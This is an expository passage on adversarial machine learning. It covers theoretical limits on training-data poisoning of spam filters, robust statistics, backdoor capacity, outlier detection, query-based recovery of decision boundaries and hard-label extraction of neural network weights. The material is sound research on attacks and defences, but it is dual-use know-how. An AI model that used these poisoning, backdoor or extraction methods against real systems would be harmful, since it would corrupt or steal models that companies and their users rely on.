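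The theorem's explicit constants are too loose to give a useful figure for any particular filter. The upper bound is 36√(dε) times a logarithm, which is below 100% only if dε is less than about four in a million. The lower bound is √(dε)/36, or about 0.6 percentage points at d = 1 and ε = 0.05. The theorem does show how error grows with the attacker's share. Dividing that share by 100 divides the error by 100 in the realizable case, but divides the excess error by only about 10 in the agnostic case. Chornomaz and colleagues also show that more data doesn't remove the problem, because for every learner there is a single clean distribution on which the attacker can force an excess of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

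### Why the learner should randomize, even in public

The agnostic rate requires a randomized learner. Hanneke and colleagues had shown that an attacker with a tiny budget can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100%. For example, suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts the majority result. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so an attacker who knows the target toss can almost always turn the majority against it by changing about 100 tosses, or 1% of the data. The learner is then wrong about 98% of the time, while a blind guess would be wrong half the time.

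The learner can protect itself by drawing 100 of the 10,000 tosses at random and taking the majority of those. On average, the draw includes only one altered toss, and one toss could change the result of a 100-toss vote in about 8% of cases. For more complicated classes, Chornomaz and colleagues have the learner choose a classifier at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as its training error rises, so a few altered examples change the probabilities only slightly. They adapt this technique from differential privacy, which studies how to keep any single record from having much influence on a result.

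Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the protection can survive even if the attacker learns the random numbers in advance, which makes the learner look deterministic to him. Suppose an attack can lower the probability that the filter answers "spam" from 0.60 to 0.55. The learner draws one number r between 0 and 1 and answers "spam" if r is below that probability. The attack changes the answer only if r lies between 0.55 and 0.60, which happens 5% of the time. An attacker who sees r knows whether he will succeed, but he can't succeed more often. The proof assumes that the clean distribution is fixed before the learner draws r.

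### Making a possible failure nearly certain

The rates above are averages over targets. For one particular target, far fewer changes may be enough. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, start with a deterministic learner that has some chance p of misjudging a chosen message, where the chance comes from the random draw of the m training examples. They prove that an attacker can raise this chance to at least 1 − γ by replacing at most

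√(m · ln(1/(pγ)))

examples. All the replacements have correct labels.

The proof relies on concentration of measure, which coin tosses again illustrate. In 10,000 fair tosses, the chance of 5,116 or more heads is about 1%. But 99% of samples have at least 4,884 heads, so changing 232 tosses can turn almost any sample into one of the rare ones. Similarly, the training sets on which the learner fails may be rare, but unless they are extremely rare, nearly every training set is within roughly √m replacements of one. The attacker looks for a nearby failing set and substitutes it.

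If the original chance of failure is 1% and the attacker wants to raise it to 99%, the formula gives the following figures.

| Training examples | Replacements that suffice | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | 303 | 3.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,035 | 0.3% |
| 100,000,000 | 30,349 | 0.03% |

A cap set at a constant share of the data therefore allows this attacker more excess capacity as the dataset grows. With a 3% cap on a million examples, he could replace almost ten times as many as he needs. To rule out the attack, the cap would have to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√m. Backdoor experiments on language models also raise the question of whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or much less.

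The theorem requires the attacker to see the whole training set before acting, and its proof covers replacing examples but not injecting them. The proof shows only that a suitable set of replacements exists, and finding one could take an enormous amount of computation. Most importantly, the failure must already have some chance p of occurring with correctly labelled data. That chance can be small, since lowering p from 1% to one in a million raises the number of replacements among 10,000 examples only from 303 to 429.

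Mahloujifar and colleagues prove a similar result for the chance that a learner's average error exceeds some threshold. This is compatible with the earlier bounds on average error. If the error exceeds 2% for one training set in a hundred, the attacker can make it exceed 2% almost every time, but the theorem doesn't show that the attacker can raise it to 50%.

Gao and colleagues found that learning can still succeed under targeted attacks as long as the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the dataset, as √m does. Their method builds on a voting scheme by Levine and Feizi. For example, a company could use a fixed function of the text to sort 10,000 messages into 1,000 groups, train a small classifier on each group, and let the classifiers vote. Each injected message affects only one group, so if 850 classifiers originally label the target legitimate, 300 injected messages leave at least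 550 votes for that answer. The number of groups has to be more than twice the budget, and each group needs enough messages to train a decent classifier. As the dataset grows, both conditions can hold only if the budget's share of the data shrinks towards zero. Gao and colleagues also show that an attacker whose budget is a fixed share of the data can drive the error of linear classifiers towards 100%. Given the later rate of dε, error that high requires a VC dimension of at least about 1/ε when the problem is realizable.

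Voting can resist √m replacements because it makes an error on the target extremely unlikely before any poisoning. By the formula of Mahloujifar and colleagues, a deterministic learner can withstand 1,000 replacements among 10,000 examples only if its chance of misjudging the target without poisoning is about e⁻¹⁰⁰ or less. A single classifier trained on all the data is rarely that reliable on a given message, but a majority vote of many independently trained classifiers can be if each is right clearly more often than not.

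## Why outlying points can do more harm than their number suggests

The ε/(1 − ε) bound on average error holds wherever the attacker puts the injected points, but only for a learner that minimizes the 0-1 loss. Most learners minimize an unbounded loss, under which one distant point can outweigh many near ones. Whatever the loss, a handful of injected points can also outnumber the clean ones in outlying regions, where clean data are rare.

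### The mean and the median

Let the clean distribution P be a standard normal, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the attacker put his whole share, ε = 0.1, at a single value z. The mean of the mixture is

(1 − ε) × 0 + ε × z = 0.1z.

Points at 100 move the mean to 10, and points at 1,000 move it to 100. Both means lie far outside the clean data, whose values almost never exceed 4. Yet both mixtures are at the same total variation distance from P, exactly 0.1. The attacker can make z as large as he likes, so the probability disk contains distributions with any mean at all.

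The median m is the value with half of the distribution below it. If all the injected mass lies above m, the lower half consists entirely of clean mass, and

(1 − ε)Φ(m) = 1/2,

where Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below m. This gives Φ(m) = 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and m ≈ 0.14. The answer is the same for points at 1, 100 or 1,000. An attacker who can reach the whole disk can also take a tenth of the mass away from the low values, which raises the limit to about 0.25, but distance still makes no difference.

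The mean minimizes the average squared distance to the data, so each point pulls on it in proportion to its distance. The median minimizes the average absolute distance, so each point pulls it toward itself with equal strength, however far away it is.

Statisticians summarize this contrast with the breakdown point. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda, 2014) defines it for a sample of m points as the largest fraction k/m for which an attacker who replaces k points cannot move the estimate arbitrarily far. The breakdown point of the mean is 0, since replacing one point is enough to move it arbitrarily far. For the median it is just under one half, or 49.9% when m is 1,000.

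An estimate with a high breakdown point can still become inaccurate. An attacker who injects 30% of the data can move the median of a standard normal to 0.57, and one who injects 49% can move it to 2.06, which is higher than about 98% of the clean data.

### Leverage in a linear classifier

A classifier trained with the hinge loss responds to outlying points more like the mean than the median, even though the hinge loss grows linearly, as absolute distance does. The score multiplies each weight by the input, so a point with a large input has a large effect on the weights during training.

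Suppose a filter uses one feature, x, which equals +1 in all spam and −1 in all legitimate mail. Its score is wx, with no constant. With w = 1, the filter classifies all 1,000 clean messages correctly and has no hinge loss on them. The attacker now injects a single message with x = D and the label legitimate. For w between 0 and 1, the total loss is

1,000(1 − w) + (1 + Dw).

Raising w by 0.01 reduces the loss on clean messages by 10 and increases the loss on the injected message by 0.01D. If D is 500, the learner chooses w = 1, and the loss on the injected message is 501. If D is 2,000, the learner chooses w = −1/2,000, and the filter misclassifies every clean message.

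The injected message is 0.1% of the training data, so a learner that minimized the 0-1 loss would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy to it. With 30 such messages, the distance D would only have to exceed about 33, because the number of points and their distance multiply. Leverage is a point's power to move a fitted rule through its unusual input.

Kanamori and colleagues attribute the fragility of support vector machines (SVMs) to the unbounded hinge loss and discuss a simple remedy, the ramp loss, which caps the hinge loss at 1. In the example with D = 2,000, the total loss is now 1 for w = 1 and 1,000 for w = −1/2,000, so the learner keeps the right filter. However, the ramp loss is not convex, so a standard algorithm may stop at a solution that is not the best one.

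A limit that is small relative to the whole dataset may be large relative to one part of it. Kanamori and colleagues' method drops a fixed fraction μ of the training examples, those that the classifier gets most badly wrong. They prove that its breakdown point equals μ under certain conditions on the settings, one of which is that μ is less than half the smaller class's share of the data. If spam makes up only 2% of the training data, an attacker who can replace 1% of all the data can replace half of the spam, and no choice of the other settings restores the guarantee.

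### When a distant point does nothing

The message with x = 2,000 did its damage along the one feature that separates spam from legitimate mail. Suppose instead that it contains 2,000 copies of a word that appears in no clean message. The learner can fit the message by giving that word a tiny weight, which leaves the filter's answers on clean mail unchanged. If the message used the word only twice, the weight would have to be a thousand times larger, and a learner that penalizes large weights might change other weights instead.

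*Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (Nakayama, 2026) analyses this for a classifier that allows no training mistakes and chooses the widest possible gap between the classes. The analysis assumes very many features, few training points, and outliers that lie at right angles to the difference between the two classes. One simulation used 20,000 features, ten clean points in each class, and one outlier labelled as class 2. The distance below is the square of how far the outlier lies from the midpoint between the classes, with an allowance for noise, divided by a similar measure of how far apart the classes are.

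| Relative squared distance of the outlier | Class 1 test points misclassified |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% |
| 0.15 | 94.8% |
| 0.19 | 51.0% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% |
| 0.40 or more | 0% |

Here the near outlier does the harm. The classifier must give it a score of at least 1, and the easiest way to do so is to raise the constant, which shifts the whole boundary towards class 1. The effects of several outliers add up, so four at the same squared distance have the same effect as one at a quarter of that squared distance. Outliers of equal strength in both classes cancel out, so the boundary does not move.

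Nakayama describes the right-angle assumption as typical of unrelated directions in high dimensions, but an attacker can choose his direction, so the result probably fits accidental errors in data better than attacks. Still, it shows that harm does not always increase with distance.

### Outnumbering clean data in a sparse region

The message with the unused word did not change how the filter classifies clean mail, but it determined that word's weight because no clean examples contained the word. Any future message that uses the word often enough now gets the label the attacker chose.

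Let R be a region of the input space, such as all messages in Portuguese. A fraction (1 − ε)P(R) of the training data is clean and lies in R, and a fraction εA(R) is injected and lies in R. The injected share within the region is therefore

εA(R) / ((1 − ε)P(R) + εA(R)).

Suppose the attacker supplies 0.1% of the training data and puts all of it in R, so that ε = 0.001 and A(R) = 1. If one clean message in 10,000 lies in R, the injected share there is 0.001/0.0010999, or about 91%. In a training set of a million messages, R would contain 1,000 injected messages and about 100 clean ones. The table shows the same attack on regions of other sizes.

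| Clean probability of the region | Clean messages there, per million training messages | Injected share there |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99% |

A cap on the poisoned fraction of the whole training set gives very little protection for inputs that clean data almost never contain. If the poisoned fraction is ε and the attacker puts all of it in one region R, poisoned points outnumber clean ones there whenever P(R), the region's share of the clean data, is below ε/(1 − ε). To keep a clean majority among messages of a kind that makes up one in 10,000, a company would need a cap of about 0.01%. No cap above zero can guarantee a clean majority among inputs that never occur in clean data.

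This is consistent with the bound on average error. If the attacker spreads his points over several regions, the regions where his points outnumber the clean ones have a combined clean probability of less than ε/(1 − ε). In the example, getting every message in R wrong adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average error, and a company that tests its filter on 1,000 clean messages would probably see none from R.

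Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, apply the formula at a single input. They assume an ideal learner, whose estimate of each label's probability matches the training distribution exactly. Its estimate for the attacker's label is then a weighted average of the clean probability and 1, with the local injected share as the weight on 1. Injected points can therefore dominate the estimate where the clean density is low. With a local injected share of 91%, the estimate for a label whose clean probability is 1% rises to 91%.

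### Whether the learner can follow the attacker there

Real learners may be too rigid to treat a small region separately. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) measures the flexibility to do so by memorization capacity, the number of separate sets of inputs to which the available classifiers can give any combination of labels while still classifying clean data correctly with probability 1.

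If a linear filter counts 10,000 words but clean mail uses only 9,000 of them, clean data do not constrain the other 1,000 weights. The filter can therefore memorize any label for each of 1,000 kinds of message, each consisting of one unused word. A filter that counted only the 9,000 words could not do this, because it would ignore the unused ones.

Manoj and Blum consider a learner that minimizes training error, in the case where some classifier available to it makes no errors on clean data. They prove that a backdoor attack can succeed in a setting like that of the unused words if the attacker injects enough examples. The number required grows with the VC dimension and the success rate the attacker wants, but not with the amount of clean data. A number that is enough against 10,000 clean messages is also enough against a million, where it is a share about a hundred times smaller.

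They also describe a case in which the attack can be detected. Suppose a gap of known width separates the clean classes, the learner requires a gap of that width, and each injected example differs from a clean one by no more than that width. Once there are enough mislabelled examples, no classifier fits the whole training set, and this failure reveals the contamination. The attacker is worse off here because the injected examples must stay close to the clean data.

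*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) reaches a compatible conclusion from bounds on a poisoned model's error. Backdoor examples farther from the clean data do less to disturb the model's performance on clean inputs. For a given distance, the attack works best in the direction in which the clean density falls off fastest. A point can therefore lie where clean data is rare without being very far from the clean data in ordinary units.

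### Early experiments on distance and detection

Researchers noticed early that distant points are easy to spot, even when they make strong attacks. Andrea Paudice and colleagues tested this in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. In their two-feature example, each class had a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.8. The best attack point lay on the edge of the permitted square, where every point is more than three standard deviations from both class centres. They attacked a linear classifier trained on squared error, which rises even faster with distance than the hinge loss.

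They then attacked the same type of classifier on two real datasets. From Spambase, a standard collection of emails, they used 200 training messages with 54 features that recorded whether certain terms appeared. From MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used 800 training images of ones and sevens. In the strongest attack they added 20 points for every 100 clean ones, so the added points made up 16.7% of the total. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm but did not account for any filter.

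For the defence, Paudice and colleagues assumed the company had checked a small separate set of examples by hand. One of their filters measured the distance from each new point to the nearest of 20 trusted points with the same label, and removed the point if that distance was greater than it would be for 99% of trusted points. The table gives average test errors over ten random splits of the data.

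| Attack | Error before the attack | Error after it, without a filter | Error after it, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, optimized points | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Spambase, random label flips | 11.2% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| MNIST, optimized points | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

On MNIST, the error rose by 35 percentage points. With unlimited data, the same number of injected points could have raised the error of a learner that minimized the 0-1 loss by at most 20 percentage points. The gap suggests that the choice of loss function contributed much of the damage, but its size is uncertain because the results without a filter had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across splits.

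Without a filter, an attacker who flips the labels of existing messages at random does slightly less harm than one who optimizes his points. But the filter removes far less of the harm from random flips, because a flipped message keeps its genuine text and so lies closer to the data, on average, than an optimized point does. With the filter in place, random flips do more harm than optimized points.

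Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, concluded that a competent attacker would plan for detection. They criticized earlier attacks for keeping points within an arbitrary boundary. A pixel has a limited range of values, but the count of a word in an email has no effective upper limit, so the researcher's choice of boundary largely determines how strong the attack looks and how easy it is to detect.

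They replaced this boundary with a penalty. If W is the damage to the classifier and Λ measures how outlying the injected point is, the attacker maximizes

W − φΛ,

where φ sets how much he cares about detection. In their main version, the penalty is zero as long as the injected point lies within a chosen distance of some existing data point, and infinite beyond it. The limit then follows the shape of the data.

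Frederickson and colleagues mixed two attack points with 40 genuine ones from each of three datasets, covering spam, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. Three of the four outlier detectors ranked the original attack's points as the most suspicious every time. With the penalty, the attack points rarely ranked highest, and their outlier scores were usually much lower.

A further experiment measured how much damage the attacker gave up to get past a filter. The classifier learned from 50 clean points in two artificial classes plus one injected point, and results were averaged over 50 runs. Without a filter, the injected point reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%, a loss of 8.3 percentage points from less than 2% of the data. With filters that removed any point more than 1, 3 or 5 units from its nearest neighbour, the attacker could reduce accuracy only to 94.1%, 94.2% and 93.9%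 respectively. If the injected point exceeded the filter's limit, it was removed and the attack had no effect.

These experiments show a trade-off between distance and average error, but only for simple linear classifiers. Frederickson and colleagues recommend a strict filter in this example, although their three filters gave almost the same accuracy. They expected the pattern to extend to other stable learners but did not test any.

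Later work has narrowed what one can conclude from both 2018 papers. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* observes that linear classifiers on some datasets resist the best known attacks even without a filter. For classes with bell-shaped distributions, it proves that a linear learner can be robust if the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the set of permitted injected points is small. The size of the drop in accuracy on Spambase or MNIST therefore depends partly on the dataset. The work on backdoors also changed the attacker's goal. A backdoor attacker wants control only over inputs that clean data never contain, not average damage, so he has no reason to keep his injected points near the clean data to cause errors there.

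### Rare but genuine data

When some of the rare data are genuine, an outlying point can do harm even if few future inputs will resemble it, and a filter may not remove it.

Suppose 5 of the company's 1,000 clean messages are in Portuguese, all from one new customer, and the attacker injects 30 Portuguese messages labelled spam. As with the rival's bids, a flexible enough filter will block the customer's mail. The filter's average error will hardly change, because few messages resemble the injected ones.

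Now suppose the company removes outlying messages before training. A threshold that keeps 99% of genuine mail removes about 10 of the 1,000 clean messages. It removes the most unusual ones, which may well include all 5 in Portuguese. If it does, the spam filter has no Portuguese examples and has to extrapolate from other mail, so it may misclassify the customer's next message even if nobody attacks.

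Average test error is a poor guide to this harm. On clean Spambase data, the distance-based filters that Paudice and colleagues tried raised the error from 11.2% to at most 11.7%, even when the threshold removed about a tenth of the genuine messages. The small increase suggests that filtering had little effect on typical mail, but it doesn't show which messages the filter removed or whether the classifier still handled others like them.

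Rare data may also be the first sign of a change. Frederickson and colleagues warn that a strict filter will treat genuine drift in the data as outliers. If the company wins more customers in Brazil, Portuguese might grow from 0.5% of its mail to 10%. A filter that compares new messages with last year's trusted sample could keep removing the Portuguese ones.

A company without a trusted sample faces a worse problem, because it has to judge each message against data the attacker has already contaminated. If the attacker's 30 messages are nearly identical, each has close neighbours and looks normal to a nearest-neighbour detector. The customer's 5 genuine messages differ from one another, so they look more isolated, and the detector could remove them and keep the injected ones.

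## An attacker who can locate the decision boundary exactly

An attacker who knows where a filter's decision boundary lies can choose better places for his injected messages. A common assumption is that he can learn this through label queries, in which he submits an input of his choice and sees only the class that the classifier returns. A spammer might open an account with a mail provider, send messages to it and note which ones land in the spam folder. With unlimited queries, he can find a point as close to the boundary as he likes.

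### Finding one boundary point

The attacker starts with two inputs that get different labels, so the boundary must cross the line between them at least once. He then uses bisection, querying the midpoint, keeping the half whose ends have different labels, and repeating. Each query halves the distance between the ends, so 20 queries reduce it to about a millionth of the starting distance, and 30 reduce it to about a billionth. Reducing a starting distance D to a tolerance τ takes log₂(D/τ) queries, rounded up.

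One wrong answer can permanently send the search into the wrong half. If each answer is independently wrong with probability 5%, all 20 answers are right only 36% of the time. Asking each question nine times and taking the majority answer raises this to more than 99.9%, but takes 180 queries. Repetition doesn't help if the same input always gets the same wrong answer.

### Recovering a linear boundary

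Suppose a filter's score is 3a + b − 12, where a and b count two words. An empty message scores −12, so the filter labels it legitimate. The attacker reaches the boundary at a = 4 if he adds only the first word, and at b = 12 if he adds only the second. The weights are therefore in the ratio 1/4 to 1/12, or 3 to 1, and the boundary is the line through those two points.

The same method works for any number of words. If the starting message has score s, and changing the count of word i by tᵢ brings the message to the boundary, then s + wᵢtᵢ = 0 and wᵢ = −s/tᵢ. The attacker doesn't know the size of s but doesn't need it, because multiplying all the weights and the constant by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it was.

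A linear filter that counts 57 words has 57 weights and a constant. Their common scale doesn't affect the boundary, so 57 suitable crossings determine it. Finding them at 20 queries each takes 1,140 queries. Each answer gives at most one bit, and 57 numbers known to one part in a million contain about 1,140 bits, so no method that sees only labels could use far fewer queries against every possible linear filter.

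Several conditions have to hold:

- The attacker knows that the boundary is linear and which features the filter uses.
- He can submit any point on the lines he searches, and the filter stays the same while he does so.
- Each line has ends with different labels. If a word has zero weight, changing its count alone never changes the label.
- The crossings are well spread out. If they lie close together, small errors in their positions can tilt the estimated boundary a long way.

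Real messages contain whole numbers of words, which limits precision. If the label changes between 3 and 4 copies of a word, the attacker knows its relative weight only to within about a third. If the attacker starts from a message much farther from the boundary, so that the label changes between 300 and 301 copies, the uncertainty falls to about a third of a percent.

### Boundaries that are not linear

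Bisection finds a point on any boundary, but 57 points give little information about a boundary that curves or has many corners. An attacker who only wants to get a message past the filter may not need to know the rest of the boundary. *Adversarial Learning* (2005), by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, asks how many queries it takes to find a change close to the smallest one that evades a linear classifier. Blaine Nelson and co-authors later extended the question to convex-inducing classifiers, where one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) treats this kind of near-optimal evasion as a partial form of reverse engineering.

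Suppose the blocked messages form a convex region, and the size of a change to a message is the total number of words added or removed. With 57 distinct words, the changes of size at most c form a shape with 114 corners, each of which is a change of size c that only adds or only removes a single word. If the filter blocks all 114 corners, it must also block everything between them, because the blocked region is convex. If one corner gets through, the attacker has a successful message. A bisection on c takes at most 114 queries per step, or 2,280 for 20 steps. (This treats counts as continuous and allows them to be negative.) The attacker ends up with an evading message that requires nearly the smallest possible change, but he still doesn't know where most of the boundary lies.

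Some learners produce boundaries that require far more queries. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) considers an evasion attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set or the learner's random choices. After querying the classifier, he must commit to a plan for altering every input by a limited amount. In the basic definition, he succeeds if this plan causes at least half as much error as the best plan of an attacker who knows the classifier exactly.

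Their general lower bound on the number of queries comes from counting the attacker's possible plans. With q yes-or-no answers, he can end up with at most 2^q different plans. If each plan works against at most a fraction p of the classifiers that training might have produced, his chance of success is at most 2^q·p. If p is one in a million, he needs at least 20 queries to succeed 99% of the time.

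Głuch and Urbanke apply this bound to the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. In their two-dimensional example, the clean data lie along two parallel lines, one for each class. The attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training points to do a certain constant fraction of the maximum damage. The boundary in one place depends only on nearby training points, so probing there reveals almost nothing about the boundary farther away. For a type of quadratic neural network on a different artificial task, their lower bound grows with the number of input dimensions. These results concern evasion on two simple distributions, but they show that the number of queries needed to learn a boundary depends on the learning algorithm as well as the number of features.

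### Extracting neural networks from labels

Since 2024, cryptographers have made progress on recovering the weights of a neural network from labels alone. They study networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network's scores are linear in the input, so the decision boundary is flat. The boundary usually bends where a neuron switches.

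In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) use these bends to recover a network's weights. Their attacker finds a boundary point by bisection and follows the boundary until it changes direction. At the bend, some neuron's input is exactly zero, which gives an equation for its weights. Enough bends from the same neuron determine its weights up to a common factor, and a further test determines the sign. The attacker then repeats the process for the next layer.

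They tested the steps on an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, which labelled 52% of test images correctly. Recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours. These times leave out important parts of a real attack. They assumed that the earlier layers were already known perfectly, computed some quantities from the network's internals instead of from queries, and did not count the time needed to sort bends by neuron. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a simple version of the sorting step would take weeks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper on this bottleneck, reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude.

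The attack also depends on seeing each neuron switch between active and inactive. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) shows that some neurons in deeper layers are almost always active, and that the number of queries needed to see one switch can grow exponentially with depth. If a neuron never switches, the original attack cannot recover its weights, however many queries it makes. The paper's partial solution infers the combined effect of such neurons from the next layer. The resulting copy gives the right answers as long as those neurons stay in their usual state.

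In September 2026, the same researchers reported what they believe is the first complete extraction of trained deep ReLU networks using only the labels they output, without access to their internals. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) attacked networks with 784 inputs and 16 neurons in each hidden layer, trained on images of digits or clothing.

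| Hidden layers | Parameters | Label queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13,546 | about 5.3 billion | about 390,000 |
| 6 | 14,090 | about 106 billion | about 7.5 million |

At a thousand queries per second, collecting the answers would take about two months for the smaller network and more than three years for the larger one. Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, which does not directly measure agreement on real images. The attacker also had to know the network's architecture and be able to submit any real-valued input to a network that computes with high precision.

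An attacker can learn the exact decision boundary of these small networks, but doing so takes a lot of work. Many attackers would settle for an approximation. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) describe an attacker who collects his own sample of data, labels it with the target classifier where he can, and trains a surrogate classifier on those labels. They warn that the surrogate is unreliable where data are rare, because its training does little to constrain its output there. An attacker interested in outlying inputs therefore has more reason to query the target directly in those regions.

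### What probing does not reveal

Many different training sets produce the same boundary. For example, the earlier filter that minimizes the hinge loss on a single feature has its boundary at zero whether the company has 100 clean messages or 10,000. A single injected message labelled legitimate, at a distance D on the spam side, reverses this filter only if D exceeds the number of clean messages, so an attacker who knows the exact boundary still doesn't know whether D = 1,000 is enough.

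Probing can give an attacker hints about the training data. If adding a million copies of a word never changes a label, the filter probably gives that word no weight, perhaps because it appears in no training message. An attacker might be able to use such a word as the pattern for a backdoor. But the word might instead be equally common in spam and legitimate mail, or the company might have set the filter to ignore it.

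The attacker has measured the current filter's boundary, but his injected messages affect the next filter. To predict how the boundary will move, he needs to know how the company trains the filter and what clean data it will use. He could simulate the training on his own data, but the accuracy of his prediction would depend on how closely that data and his guess about the algorithm match what the company uses.

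A company may never disclose which training messages its rule removes as suspicious. The attacker can query the spam filter a million times without learning which of his messages the company discarded. He could inject a message that would have a visible effect, wait for the company to retrain, and check for that effect. Bisecting the removal threshold this way takes one retraining per step. If the company retrains weekly and everything else stays the same, 20 steps take 20 weeks.

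Even with unlimited queries, an attacker also cannot predict the next draw of a rule that randomizes, only estimate its probabilities. Distinguishing a 50% chance of the answer "spam" from a 51% chance with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 queries at the same input, so finding where the chance crosses one half takes far longer than ordinary bisection.

### The argument for assuming a strong attacker

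Few real attackers can probe a filter without limit, so the assumption that they can locate its boundary exactly needs a justification. The usual one begins with the claim that secrecy may fail. An employee might leak the model, or an attacker might reconstruct enough of it from queries. The attacker might also build a surrogate model and rely on transferability, the tendency of an attack designed for one model to work on another. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) observe in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that transferability makes secrecy less useful as a defence.

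An informed attacker can ignore what he knows, so he can use every strategy available to an ignorant attacker with the same capacity. If no strategy of the informed attacker does more than 3 percentage points of damage, no strategy of the ignorant one does either. The bound ε/(1 − ε) applies to both because its derivation doesn't depend on what the attacker knows.

This reasoning is sound, but it applies only to differences in what attackers know. A guarantee against an all-knowing attacker with 30 messages does not cover an ignorant one with 300. The reasoning also doesn't show that the company should choose the defence with the best guarantee. The error rates below are invented.

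| | Error against an uninformed attacker | Error against a fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Strict defence | 4% | 4% |
| Lenient defence | 2% | 6% |

The strict defence has the better worst case. If q is the probability that the attacker is fully informed, the lenient defence has an expected error of 2 + 4q percent, which is lower than the strict defence's 4% whenever q is below one half. A company that cares about average error and has good reason to think its attackers know little would over-defend by choosing the strict defence. That choice might harm customers with unusual but genuine mail.

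The case for assuming the strongest attacker therefore depends on what the company gives up for the extra protection and how confident it can be about what attackers don't know. The case seems strongest when a robust learner performs almost as well on clean data as an ordinary one. It is weaker when protection means discarding much of the rare data, although a company can rarely check its estimate of q.

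Suciu and colleagues raise a related objection, that attack research gives an inaccurate picture of the threat to real systems when its experiments overestimate the attacker. They point out that a commercial malware detector may use a published architecture but train it on private data, using both known features and secret ones such as a program's reputation score. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" both describe an attacker on such a system poorly.

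### Attackers who know less

Researchers have defined several levels of knowledge between these extremes. Biggio and colleagues use the terms perfect and limited knowledge for evasion attacks, and *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) studies a blind attacker who injects training data.

| Attacker | Trained classifier | Data | Learning method | Label queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
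| Perfect knowledge | Known | Not needed for evasion | Type known | Not needed |
| Limited knowledge | Unknown | Has a separate sample from the same distribution | Type known | Used where available |
| Query-bounded (Głuch and Urbanke) | Unknown | Knows the distribution but not the training set | Known | Up to a fixed number |
| Blind | Unknown | Knows only a family that contains the distribution | Unknown | None |

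Beatson and colleagues think it is often unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the training set or the clean distribution. The attacker would need inside access or would have to solve the same estimation problem as the learner. They accept that assuming query access is reasonable in some settings, but note that the attacker may not get immediate feedback.

The blind attacker can still do provable harm by imitating another distribution. Suppose the clean data follow either F₁ or F₂, and the learner must determine which. If the attacker makes a fraction ε of the data come from the other distribution, the learner sees either (1 − ε)F₁ + εF₂ or (1 − ε)F₂ + εF₁. The difference between these mixtures is 1 − 2ε times the difference between F₁ and F₂. With ε = 0.4, the two cases are a fifth as far apart as they would be without the attack. The attacker doesn't know which distribution the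 clean data follow, so he may imitate the wrong one. The result bounds the learner's error in the worst case, where he imitates the right one.

Beatson and colleagues express the harm as a loss of data. Under mimicry, their lower bound on the error of the best possible learner is the same as if it had only

n(1 − 2ε)²/ε

clean examples instead of n. At ε = 0.4 this is a tenth of n, and at ε = 0.3 it is 53%. At ε = 0.25 it equals n, so below that share the formula gives no evidence of harm. For the company with 30 injected messages, it is about 30 times n. This doesn't prove that a blind attacker with a small share is harmless, since the bounds may not be tight, but the proven damage starts at shares far above the usual caps.

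Experiments show that some attacks need little information. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes required only the victim's language. Suciu and colleagues tested a broader range of limits with a framework they call FAIL, which describes an attacker along four dimensions:

- **Features:** which features of the data he knows.
- **Algorithm:** what he knows about the learning method.
- **Instances:** which training examples he has.
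- **Leverage:** which features he can change.

A spammer might know that a filter counts words but not that it also uses the sender's reputation score. He might have a few hundred emails similar to the company's but not the company's own, and he might control the text of a message but not all of its headers.

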